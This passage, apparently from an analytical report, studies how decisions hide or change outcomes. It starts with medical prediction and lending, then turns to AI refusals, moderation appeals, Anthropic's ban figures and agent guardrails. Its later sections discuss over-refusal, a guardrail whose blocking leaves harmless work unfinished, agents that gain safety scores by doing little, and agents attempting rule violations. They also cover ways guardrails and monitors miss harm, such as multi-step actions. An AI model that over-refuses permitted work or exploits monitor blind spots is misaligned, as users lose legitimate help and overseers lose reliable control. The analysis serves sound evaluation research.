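A performative prediction can also look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose 100 hospital patients each have a 40% risk of sepsis, and early treatment halves that risk. A correct model predicts 40 cases. The staff then treat all 100 patients, and 20 develop sepsis. An analyst who compares the 40 predicted cases with the 20 actual ones would conclude that the model's predictions are twice as high as they should be.

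If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will predict a 20% risk for similar patients. If the software warns only at 30% or above, the next 100 patients will get no warning and no early treatment, and 40 of them will develop sepsis. If the hospital then retrains on these newer records, the prediction will return to 40% and the warnings will resume until the next retraining.

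Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it already best fits the data its own use produces, so retraining wouldn't change it. The hospital's model never becomes stable because a small rise in its prediction, from just under 30% to just over, switches treatment on for everyone.

Retraining reaches a stable model if the data respond gradually enough, specifically if *εβ*/*γ* is less than 1. Here *ε* measures how far the data shift when the model changes, *β* measures how strongly that shift affects training, and *γ* measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting.

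For example, suppose the staff treat a share of patients equal to the predicted risk, *p*. The rate of sepsis is then 0.4 − 0.2*p*. Starting from a prediction of 40%, repeated retraining gives 32%, then 33.6%, and approaches a stable value of 33.3%. Each round cuts the distance from that value by four-fifths, because *εβ*/*γ* is 0.2.

The stable model is accurate, but the hospital treats only a third of its patients, and 33 in 100 develop sepsis. Treating everyone would reduce that to 20. The stable prediction also may not have the lowest error. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg and Sanguino Bautiste, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes stability from *performative optimality*, which means having the lowest possible performative risk. In this example, a prediction of 36% would have a slightly lower squared error than 33.3% (0.2214 instead of 0.2222). It would overstate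 the resulting rate of 32.8%, but it would prompt more treatment, making sepsis rarer and easier to predict.

The hospital could avoid the problem by recording who received treatment and separately estimating patients' risk with and without it. As with estimates for rejected applicants, this works only if some similar patients go untreated and the staff's choices don't depend on unrecorded signs of illness.

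In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a general trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from the results. In the worst case they consider, the people in the training sample behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. The model would then look reliable on the available data when it isn't.

### Forecasts of death

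Fybish and Susnjak contrast warnings that lead to prevention with forecasts that lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors stop treatment because of the forecast, the patient's death makes the forecast look right.

Suppose a hospital gives a demanding treatment to two groups of 100 patients. With treatment, 60 patients in the first group and 20 in the second die. Without it, 90 in the first group would die. A model correctly predicts risks of 60% and 20%. The doctors decide the treatment isn't worthwhile at a 60% risk and stop giving it to the first group, so 90 of those patients die. The model's AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.85, although its use has led to 30 more deaths.

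*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) mathematically describes a set of models that harm patients and still separate them well by risk afterward. In this example, comparing predicted risks with actual death rates would reveal a change, because the model predicted that 60% would die and 90% did. But if the hospital responds by retraining, the model will predict 90%, the doctors will continue to withhold treatment, and 90% will die again. The retrained model matches the outcomes perfectly and is performatively stable.

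The paper proves that if a model's predictions match outcomes both before and after deployment, using the model hasn't changed those outcomes, so it was useless for making decisions. The retrained model is an example, because doctors who follow it keep doing what they were already doing. A hospital that required predictions to match outcomes at both times would reject any model that helped patients by changing their treatment.

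### Recovery after cardiac arrest

The cardiac arrest study in the previous section shows how many outcomes such decisions can hide. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* covers 2,497 adults admitted to one center between 2010 and July 2022 who were unresponsive after their hearts restarted. The researchers had clear outcomes for 1,068, of whom 726 recovered and 342 didn't. For the other 1,429 (57%), doctors limited treatment, or another fatal problem such as organ failure arose, before anyone could tell whether the brain would recover.

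Earlier researchers often counted all such patients as failures to recover, which is like counting every rejected applicant as a default. The resulting models mostly learn when doctors tend to stop treatment. In this study, three to five experts read a summary of each unclear case and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left the hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven options, ranging from no chance to more likely than not.

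The researchers then trained models with different amounts of weight on the experts' estimates. The two models that used these estimates also gave extra weight to patients known to have had poor outcomes.

| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Squared error, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
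| Strong weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

These models had similar AUCs, but AUC alone doesn't show how their predicted chances of recovery differed. The first gave the unclear cases much better chances than the experts did, and the other two, which used the experts' estimates, were too pessimistic about patients with known outcomes. Predicting the average recovery rate of 68% for every patient with a known outcome would have given a squared error of 0.218, lower than the error of either model that used the experts' estimates.

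The results don't show which model is best for the unclear cases. Patients whose doctors continued treatment were probably less ill, so a model trained only on them may overestimate how well the others would have done. But the experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to stop treatment. Hospitals that rarely withdraw treatment could provide better evidence, much as lenient judges do in contraction.

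### Verification bias

In other cases, doctors don't change the outcome but never look for it. They usually order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, only for patients who seem likely to have the disease. Estimating a screening test's accuracy from these patients alone can lead to *verification bias*, which Begg and Greenes analyzed in *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias* (1983).

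Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease. A screening test flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 healthy people. Its sensitivity, the share of sick people it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, is 90%. Doctors biopsy all 170 people the test flagged and 83 of the other 830. Of those 83, 2 turn out to have the disease.

Among the people who had biopsies, the test flagged 80 of 82 sick people and cleared 81 of 171 healthy ones, so its sensitivity appears to be 98% and its specificity 47%. If the doctors chose the 83 people who tested negative at random from everyone with a negative test, an analyst can count each of them as ten people and recover the true figures. If the doctors chose people with worrying symptoms, the outcomes are missing not at random and this correction fails.

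### Heart attacks and untested patients

Selective testing can reverse a model's ranking. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies models that detect acute coronary syndrome from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart and includes heart attacks and unstable angina. Some forms are easy to see on an ECG, but unstable angina can occur with a normal one. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries (catheterization), which they do only for selected patients.

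Suppose 1,000 patients have abnormal ECGs, and 300 of them have the disease. Another 1,000 have normal ECGs, and 100 of them have a form of the disease that doesn't show on an ECG. Doctors test half of the abnormal group, without regard to anything else. In the normal group, they choose whom to test based on symptoms, and test 90 of the 100 patients with the disease and 90 of the 900 without it.

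| ECG | Diseased among tested | Diseased among untested |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 150 of 500 (30%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Normal | 90 of 180 (50%) | 10 of 820 (1%) |

A model trained on the tested patients will score normal ECGs as more dangerous than abnormal ones. That is correct for tested patients but badly wrong for untested ones, whom the model should help doctors assess. Weighting patients by how often doctors test people with similar ECGs wouldn't help, because every tested patient with a normal ECG would get the same weight and their rate would stay at 50%. Weights of this kind also failed in the researchers' simulations. Weights that accounted for the doctors' other information worked, but a hospital can use them only if it recorded that information.

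The researchers looked for this pattern in data from an emergency department. They trained three models on 2,437 visits in which patients underwent catheterization, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days. The models' AUCs for these patients were between 0.740 and 0.770. They then tested the models on 65,854 visits in which patients had neither catheterization nor a stress test. Nobody had examined these patients' arteries, so the researchers checked who had a major cardiovascular event within 30 days. The AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

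Part of this drop could come from switching to a different outcome. Not every missed case leads to an event within 30 days, and events can have other causes. Some patients may also have been too frail for catheterization, and a model trained to find blocked arteries could give them low scores even though they were very ill.

A second experiment used the same test outcome and the same untested patients as the first, and changed only what the models had learned to predict. The researchers trained models on data from Chongqing, China, where all 18,909 patients had their arteries examined, and then applied the models to the untested patients.

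| Condition the model learned to predict | AUC for events among untested patients |
|---|---|
| Heart attack with a fully or almost fully blocked artery | 0.709 |
| Unstable angina | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.517 |

Among the tenth of patients with the lowest scores from the unstable angina model, 34.3% had an event, compared with 5.7% among the tenth with the highest. This reversal supports the researchers' explanation, because it occurred in the model for the condition that ECGs often miss. The researchers recommend training models on conditions that their inputs can reveal, and evaluating them on patients whom doctors didn't select for testing.

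Medicine sometimes has a separate estimate of how common an outcome is, which lenders lack. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, used such an estimate for breast cancer in 54,746 younger British women. About 51% had a mammogram during a ten-year period, and 3% of those women received a cancer diagnosis. According to published statistics, the rate for all such women is 2%. If *r* is the rate among the untested, then 0.51 × 3% + 0.49 × *r* = 2%, so *r* is about 1%.

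The known total determines the average risk of untested women but not which of them are at risk. To estimate that, the researchers' model also assumes that certain characteristics affect who gets a mammogram only through their effect on the risk of cancer. In simulations, both the total and this assumption generally made the estimates more accurate.

### Varying predictions to detect their effects

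A hospital can find out by experiment whether its predictions change outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose the following test, which a hospital could run before it builds a model:

1. Give each patient a prediction of high or low risk at random, with equal odds.
2. Let the staff act on these predictions as they normally would.
3. Compare how often the outcome occurs in the two groups. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the predictions affect the outcome.

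The predictions have to be random because a real model gives higher risks to sicker patients, whose outcomes would differ anyway. If the outcome occurs at rate *a* in one group and *b* in the other, the researchers estimate that each group needs at least this many people:

*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

In the sepsis example, with rates of 40% and 20%, *N* is about 40. This is optimistic, because at that size the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. A standard calculation gives about 80 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Smaller effects need much larger samples. If a lower credit score raised default from 20% to 23.2%, the formula would give about 1,270 borrowers per group, and an 80% chance of detection would require about 2,600 per group.

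The test can show that predictions affect outcomes but can't rule out an effect. If warnings helped half of the patients and harmed the other half equally, the two groups the test compares would have the same average outcome. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge this limitation and that outcomes may take a long time to arrive.

Random predictions are also hard to justify when staff will act on them, because some very sick patients would receive a low-risk label. A hospital could instead show staff the model's real predictions for some patients and withhold them for others, as the Dane County trial did with its risk score. This comparison would measure the effect of using the model without giving anyone false information.

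The researchers' only test on real data used a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, center or right of the page. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (*p* = 0.014) but not detectably in the women's (*p* = 0.87). The effect was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only 52% of the time. This is a reasonable trial of the statistics, but it gives little evidence of how often real predictions change outcomes, because an item's position isn't a prediction about the shopper.

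### Retraining when outcomes are both hidden and changed

A lender can face both problems at once, because the decisions that hide some applicants' outcomes can also change people's finances, which affects the next round of applications. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that the guarantee of reaching a stable model assumes that everyone's outcomes are known. The paper proves that retraining only on accepted loans can miss the correct model by as much as the range of possible models allows, even if the lender's decisions don't change anyone's finances.

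Their remedy combines retraining with bounds. The lender assumes a limit on how quickly the chance of repayment can change with credit score. Suppose 80% of applicants at the cut-off repay, and the lender assumes this chance changes by at most 5 percentage points for every 10 points of score. A rejected applicant 20 points below the cut-off would then have between a 70% and 90% chance of repaying, and one 100 points below would have between a 30% and 100% chance.

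The lender trains its model on the real outcomes of accepted applicants. For rejected applicants, it uses an error slightly above the worst the range allows. If a later model accepts some people whom earlier models rejected, their outcomes narrow the ranges for similar applicants. The researchers prove that the lender's model eventually stays within a fixed distance of the stable one, and that this distance is smaller when the ranges are narrower and the lender rejects fewer people.

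They tested the method in a simulation based on US credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The model's decisions raised the scores of people who were likely to repay and lowered the scores of those who weren't. By the end, the average range for rejected applicants was about 16% to 24%. The method performed almost as well as a model trained on everyone's outcomes, and it came closer to the stable model than a model trained only on accepted applicants did.

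The weak point is the assumed limit, which the researchers acknowledge a lender with a fixed cut-off can't work out from accepted loans. In the simulation, setting the limit 50% too high or too low hardly affected the model's error, but the true relationship there was known and fairly smooth. The researchers also tried estimating the limit from a small number of applicants accepted at random, so a lender may still need to approve some applicants at random. And as in the sepsis example, a stable model may be far from the best one.

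### Cancers found between screenings

If a screening program misses a breast cancer, the tumor may grow until it causes symptoms and a doctor diagnoses it. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Researchers can count these cancers to learn about mistakes among the women the program sent home, but a lender has no equivalent for the loans it never made.

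The Swedish MASAI trial used this count to judge AI-supported screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. This cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, but the reduction would not be worthwhile if they missed more cancers.

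Early results couldn't settle that question. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Those were cancers found at screening, so the researchers still had to wait to learn how many cancers each method had missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results after two years of follow-up. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

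| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the researchers' goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse by this measure. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, since a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 versus 48), but the researchers report this comparison only descriptively.

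Not every interval cancer is a radiologist's mistake. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* explains that dense breast tissue can hide a tumor and that some developing tumors show only minor signs. Because MASAI assigned women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers that no reader could have found.

Once these cancers have surfaced, researchers can also use them to test other systems on old mammograms without changing anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system this way on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The system detected 25.0% of the interval cancers. When the researchers ran it alongside normal screening at 12 sites, they had to reset its threshold because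 the mammograms differed from the earlier ones.

Sensitivity in MASAI, the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, is harder to interpret than the count of interval cancers. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of about 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the other 65 or so might have surfaced after the two years, and some might never have caused symptoms. Doctors normally treat the cancers they find, so nobody sees how those would have developed untreated. Later screening rounds could provide some evidence, because if AI is finding dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should turn up in the same women afterward.

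## Refusals, removed content and blocked actions in general-purpose AI

Operators of general-purpose AI also make decisions that hide outcomes. A chatbot refuses some requests, a moderation system takes down some posts, and a safety filter stops some of the actions that an AI agent (a model that operates software tools) tries to take. These operators may see even fewer outcomes than a lender, but unlike a lender, they can often rerun the same model on the same input to see what it would have produced.

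### What the records leave out

| Case | On record | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Refused request | The request and the refusal | The answer, and what the person would have done with it |
| Answered request | The request and the answer | What the person did with it, and whether it helped or harmed anyone |
| Removed content | The post and any appeal | Who would have read it, and what would have followed |
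| Blocked action | The action the agent tried to take | What it would have changed, and what the agent would have done next |

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and it refuses. The developer can generate the missing answer privately and check whether it is a sensible warning. But the developer can't find out whether this person wanted to protect a child or hurt someone, or whether they later found the same information elsewhere.

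Answering a request doesn't reveal its outcome either. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for medical advice. It refuses 50, and its operator later learns what happened to 19 of the 950 it answered. Without assumptions about the other 981 people, the operator's bounds on the share of people an answer would harm are 98 percentage points apart, compared with 40 for the lender with 1,000 applicants. The operator could learn more by contacting a random sample of the people the chatbot answered, provided most of the sample replied.

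Evaluators sometimes discard refusals before they score a model, much as some lenders test a credit score only on approved applicants. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, examined how this affects a bias audit. They gave three small models prompts about people with mental health conditions, half of them American and half North Korean. In the first of two data sets, Llama 3.1 refused in 43 of 60 responses about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models never refused.

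An audit that leaves out refusals can't detect that a model refuses one group more often than another, and including them didn't help in this study. A language model acting as a judge flagged responses about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as those about Americans when the researchers left refusals out, and 2.03 times as often when they included them. The ratio fell because the judge rated most polite refusals unbiased, which made the group that Llama refused more often look better treated. One word list showed a larger gap with refusals included, but only because it contained "can" and the software split "can't" into "can" and "t".

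Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the score for the answers. Only one model in their study refused anything, and that model is now old. The results therefore show how an audit can fail, but not how often current models treat groups unequally.

### Abstentions as missing data

Some systems decline a question because they are unsure of the answer. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat each abstention as a missing prediction. One of their examples is an image classifier with a free version that declines some images and a paid version that answers everything. A customer who has tried only the free version wants to know how good the paid one is.

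Let *S* be the score a prediction would get, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let *R* be 1 if the system abstains and 0 if it answers. Evaluators often report E[*S* | *R* = 0], the average score on the questions the system answered. The customer wants E[*S*], the average score if the system had to answer every question. The paper calls this the *counterfactual score*.

An evaluator can estimate the counterfactual score if two conditions familiar from lending hold. The hidden scores must be missing at random, and the system must answer every kind of question at least some of the time (overlap).

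The missing-at-random condition is much easier to meet here than in lending. Unlike a loan officer who telephones applicants, a classifier has no private information about the correct answer when it decides whether to abstain, so the condition holds as long as the test questions are independent of its training data. The evaluator also needs all the input the system received. If a chatbot refuses partly because of earlier messages and the evaluator has only the last one, the condition is no longer guaranteed.

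Overlap, the requirement that the system answer some questions of every type, is harder to meet. Suppose a system faces 600 easy questions and 400 hard ones. It answers 540 of the easy ones and gets 486 right (90%), and it answers 100 of the hard ones and gets 50 right (50%). Its accuracy on the questions it answered is 536 in 640, or 84%. If it chose which questions to answer at random within each type, each easy answer represents 1.11 questions and each hard answer represents 4, so its accuracy on all 1,000 would be about 74%. If it had never answered a hard question, its accuracy on hard questions would be unknown, and its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 94%.

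The method therefore fails for a system that always declines the same questions, because the system could be arbitrarily bad at them. Choe and colleagues argue that policy may have to enforce overlap for safety-critical systems, which would mean requiring them to answer a random sample of the questions they would otherwise decline.

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) call random abstention impractical for systems that pass hard cases to a person (*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*). A developer who can also run the model on those cases can compare its answers directly with the person's. Otherwise, an evaluator can compare cases on either side of the cut-off. Suppose a hospital's model passes a scan to a doctor when its uncertainty score reaches 0.70. Scans at 0.69 and 0.71 should be about equally hard, so a jump in accuracy between them shows the effect of involving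 the doctor. This is a regression discontinuity, like the study of credit inquiries 13 and 15 days apart. The comparison doesn't show how the model would do on scans scoring 0.95.

Developers can often recover the answer a language model declined to give. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), researchers asked models factual questions, then used a prompt that required an answer to repeat the ones a model had declined. When a model answered the same question under two prompts, both answers were right or both were wrong more than 90% of the time. This suggests that the choice of prompt had little effect on accuracy, although questions a model answers under both prompts may be easier than the ones it declines.

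### Responses behind a safety filter

Safety refusals are harder to judge because there may be no correct answer to compare with. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, used human judgments instead. Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging from safe to severe. The researchers sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 without the separate safety filter that normally screens prompts and responses. People then labeled how harmful each prompt and response was.

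Because the researchers had responses to prompts that a filter would block, they could work out what users would see under each arrangement. Filtering only responses gave users the most answers that were both safe and relevant. This is consistent with the models safely handling many prompts that a prompt filter would have blocked. Those prompts are like rejected applicants who would have repaid. Filtering both prompts and responses let fewer harmful responses through than filtering responses alone.

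The labels describe the text of a response, not what a reader would have done with it. The prompts also contained far more harmful material than ordinary traffic, so the rates don't apply to a live service. Because the models could still refuse, some answers stayed hidden even without the filter. Hu and colleagues add that a check on responses comes too late if the model has already used a tool to do harm.

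### Removed content

If a platform keeps the posts it removes, reviewers can reread them and decide whether each removal followed the rules. They also need to check posts the platform left alone. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) did both for the social network Bluesky. The researchers agreed with 83.7% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had marked as harmful. But in 1,000 posts drawn at random, they judged 4.5 times as many to be harmful as the service had, so it had caught only about 22% of the harmful posts. An audit limited to labeled posts would have produced only the 83.7% figure. Both figures depend on the researchers' judgment of what is harmful.

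Rereading a removed post doesn't show how it would have affected a conversation. Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, used language models to simulate social media users with different ages, politics and personalities. Their software ran each conversation twice, once without moderation and once with warnings or bans, and kept everything else the same. Warnings tailored to each user worked better than a standard one in these simulations, but a platform would need a real experiment to learn whether people respond the same way.

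### A lower bound from appeals

Appeals give platforms some evidence about wrongful removals without any sampling. People who appeal aren't typical of everyone whose posts are removed, so their success rate is a poor estimate of how often removals are wrong. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show that appeals still provide a lower bound. The authors work at Meta, but the paper is purely theoretical and contains no data from Meta's platforms.

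Let *D* be the number of removals and *R* the number of those removals that the platform reversed on appeal. Let *b* be the error budget, the share of removals that the platform said in advance it would allow to be wrong, and ε (epsilon) the share of reversals that were unwarranted. There are then at least (1 − ε)*R* wrongful removals, so the platform missed its target if

(1 − ε)*R*/*D* > *b*

In the paper's example, a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals. Its error budget of 3% allows 30,000 wrongful removals, so it missed its target unless at least 17,000 of the reversals (about 36.2%) were unwarranted.

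Suppose 100,000 people appealed, so 47% of them succeeded. People with good cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this rate can't be applied to all removals. But each warranted reversal still represents one wrongful removal, and any good cases that were never appealed would only add to the total. The number of warranted reversals is therefore a lower bound on the number of mistakes, even if selective appeals leave it far below the true figure. The platform doesn't have to wait for every appeal, because the count can only rise. In this example it would pass 30,000 once 64% of the reversals had arrived.

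The count of reversals can be low even when many removals were wrong. If 200,000 of the million removals were wrong but only 10,000 people appealed, the platform would reverse at most 1% of removals. It could also lower the count by rejecting more appeals, without correcting any mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues want the platform to report the result as uninformative if too few removals were open to appeal for reversals to exceed the budget.

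The bound also requires the reversals to come from the same set of removals as the total, not just from the same calendar period. The second review must use the same evidence and standard as the first, and the platform must have set its target in advance and independently of its appeals. According to the paper, mismatched records are the most likely explanation when reversals exceed the budget, so a platform should check for those first.

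The target is often missing. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy, but not to set a target beforehand. It also doesn't define "accuracy", so a platform could define it as the share of decisions it didn't reverse, in which case appeals could never show the figure to be wrong.

Comparing the reversals with a random audit tests the audit more than the moderation. Suppose an audit correctly estimates that between 5% and 7% of removals were wrong. Warranted reversals can't outnumber wrongful removals, so they can't exceed the audit's upper limit of 7% of removals. If moderation gets worse and the audit's estimate stays accurate, that limit rises too, and the comparison still doesn't reveal the decline.

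User reports of harmful posts the platform left up provide a similar bound on the share it caught. Suppose the platform removed 1,000,000 posts and later confirmed reports of 140,000 harmful posts it had missed. Even if every removal was right, it caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 harmful posts, or 88%. This holds only if the million includes every harmful post the platform removed by any method.

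### Anthropic's banned accounts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes the counts needed for part of this calculation. The latest are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), last updated in July. The earlier figures below come from its *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of bans |
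|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 0.37% |

Anthropic gives no error target on this page, so the 0.37% of bans reversed cannot be compared with one. Exceeding a 3% target would take more than 342,000 reversals, or 86% of all appeals. Even if every appeal had succeeded, only 3.5% of bans would have been reversed. We can therefore learn very little from the low figure about the 11 million bans that nobody appealed.

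The 0.37% figure may not even be a valid lower bound. The page doesn't specify whether the reversals in each period are of bans from the same period. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists several grounds for a ban, including opening an account from an unsupported location, and says staff can investigate further after an appeal. Some reversals may therefore reflect new evidence rather than a mistake in the original decision.

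Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3.3% to 10.6%. A higher rate of wrongful bans could explain the rise in successful appeals, but so could more generous reviews or a different mix of people appealing.

### Running blocked actions in a sandbox

An operator that blocks an agent's action can still record the attempt. In one condition of *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted a violation 82% of the time, but the violation took effect only 41% of the time because outside controls stopped the rest. Counting only completed violations would have missed half of the attempts.

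To learn what a blocked action would have done, the operator can run it in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the agent's environment:

1. Save the state of the files, accounts and databases at the moment the agent proposes the action.
2. Run the action on a copy of them.
3. Compare the copy before and after, and check the changes against the safety rules.

In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) replayed models' stored tool calls in this way, using a simulated organization with invented job candidates, employees and files. They could then report the changes to the organization as well as the model's description of its actions.

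A sandbox works well for an action such as deleting a folder, because it shows exactly which files would have been deleted. It works less well for an email to a customer, because someone has to invent the customer's reply and everything that follows from it.

Researchers can also run whole tasks with and without a guardrail, which is software that checks an agent's actions. *AgentGuard* (2026) did this for a coding agent and had three reviewers compare the results. In 55 of 300 runs, the agent left some harmless work unfinished because the guardrail intervened. Agents' behavior varies from run to run, so some differences may be due to chance.

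Another guardrail's mistakes suggest where such losses come from. *StepGuard* (2026) analyzed 307 false alarms on labeled test cases. In 43.6%, the agent was using a sensitive tool for a harmless purpose, and in another 25.7%, it dealt safely with something suspicious. A live system has no such labels, and a blocked action produces no result that would show the alarm was false.

### Guardrails that predict consequences

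Some guardrails use a model to predict an action's consequences before the action is taken. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests such guardrails on digital office work and simulated household tasks. It compares agents with no predictions, agents that could request a prediction and were free to ignore it, and agents with a guard that blocked an action if it predicted a violation. The table compares the first and third groups. The digital scores run from 0 to 100, and the household figure is the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety.

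| Agent's model | Digital safety score | Digital task completion | Safe household success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Mandatory checks made all four agents safer on digital work, though three completed less of it. On household tasks, only Gemini had more safe successes. With the checks, the models also processed about six times as much text for digital work and three times as much for household tasks.

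The researchers then tested the predictions separately, using recordings of agents at work. Seven models predicted whether the current action or a later one would break a safety rule, looking up to five actions ahead for digital work and two for household tasks. For several models, recall (the share of violations they flagged) fell sharply for later actions, while accuracy stayed fairly steady. As with loans, a model can miss most of the bad cases and still be accurate if bad cases are rare.

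Some curves recovered from the decline at later steps, and one model's recall held up comparatively well. Looking ahead is also harder, because the model has to guess what the agent will do next as well as whether it is dangerous. A recording shows only the path the agent took, and the later actions might never have happened if a guard had blocked the first one.

When the researchers replaced the predictions for Qwen with actual sandbox results, which gave better information about each action, its safety score stayed about the same, at 84.7, and its task completion fell to 78.3. The sandbox checked one action at a time, so it could miss harm caused by a sequence of actions. For example, an agent might safely copy a customer file into a folder and then publish the folder three steps later.

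In another test, the researchers reversed the predictions, so the guard tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does little has few chances to break rules, just as a lender that rejects nearly everyone has few loans that could default.

The researchers also replaced the guard's explanations with irrelevant text. Compared with normal predictions, safety rose by 3.5 points and task completion fell by 10.5 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude from such results that safety can improve even when agents don't properly use the predictions. But the guard kept its original risk judgments in this test, so it could still block actions it rated as dangerous, which may account for much of the gain.

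### Instructions an agent never had

Developers often give a coding agent a file of standing instructions, such as "run the tests after every edit", to load at the start of each session. In *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*, Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026) ask what transcripts of past sessions can show about which instructions belong in the file. The transcripts show whether the agent followed an instruction that was in the file, and sometimes whether following it did harm. They provide evidence about a missing instruction only when the agent fails and a reviewer traces the failure to its absence.

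The failures in the transcripts can help estimate how often the agent needed the instruction, but not how much the instruction would have improved the work. If a reviewer notices failures in 6 of 100 sessions, the agent might have needed the instruction in 6 sessions, if the reviewer noticed every failure, or in 60, if the reviewer noticed one in ten.

The researchers prove that deleting the instructions an agent ignores can remove helpful ones. Suppose the agent runs the tests only 30% of the time it should, but doing so catches serious bugs. It adds a line to the change log 95% of the time, which helps nobody. A rule that deletes the most ignored instruction will remove the one about tests, and more transcripts make this mistake more certain. After the deletion, the transcripts no longer show the bugs that testing would have caught, unless a reviewer recognizes that a failure resulted from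 the deletion.

The paper's remedy is to load each batch of instructions for a fixed number of sessions, measure how much each instruction helps when the agent follows it, and keep the best set. This resembles random approval, because it tries instructions in order to see their outcomes. A bad instruction usually does much less harm than a bad loan, though one that let the agent delete live data could do more.

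### Testing the banking remedies

Whether a remedy from banking works for AI depends on four conditions. People must agree on what counts as a bad outcome. The system must sometimes let through the kinds of cases it usually stops (this is called overlap). Users must not adapt in ways that change what the operator is measuring. The harm from letting cases through must be tolerable.

| Remedy | Agreed outcome | Overlap | Users who don't adapt | Tolerable harm |
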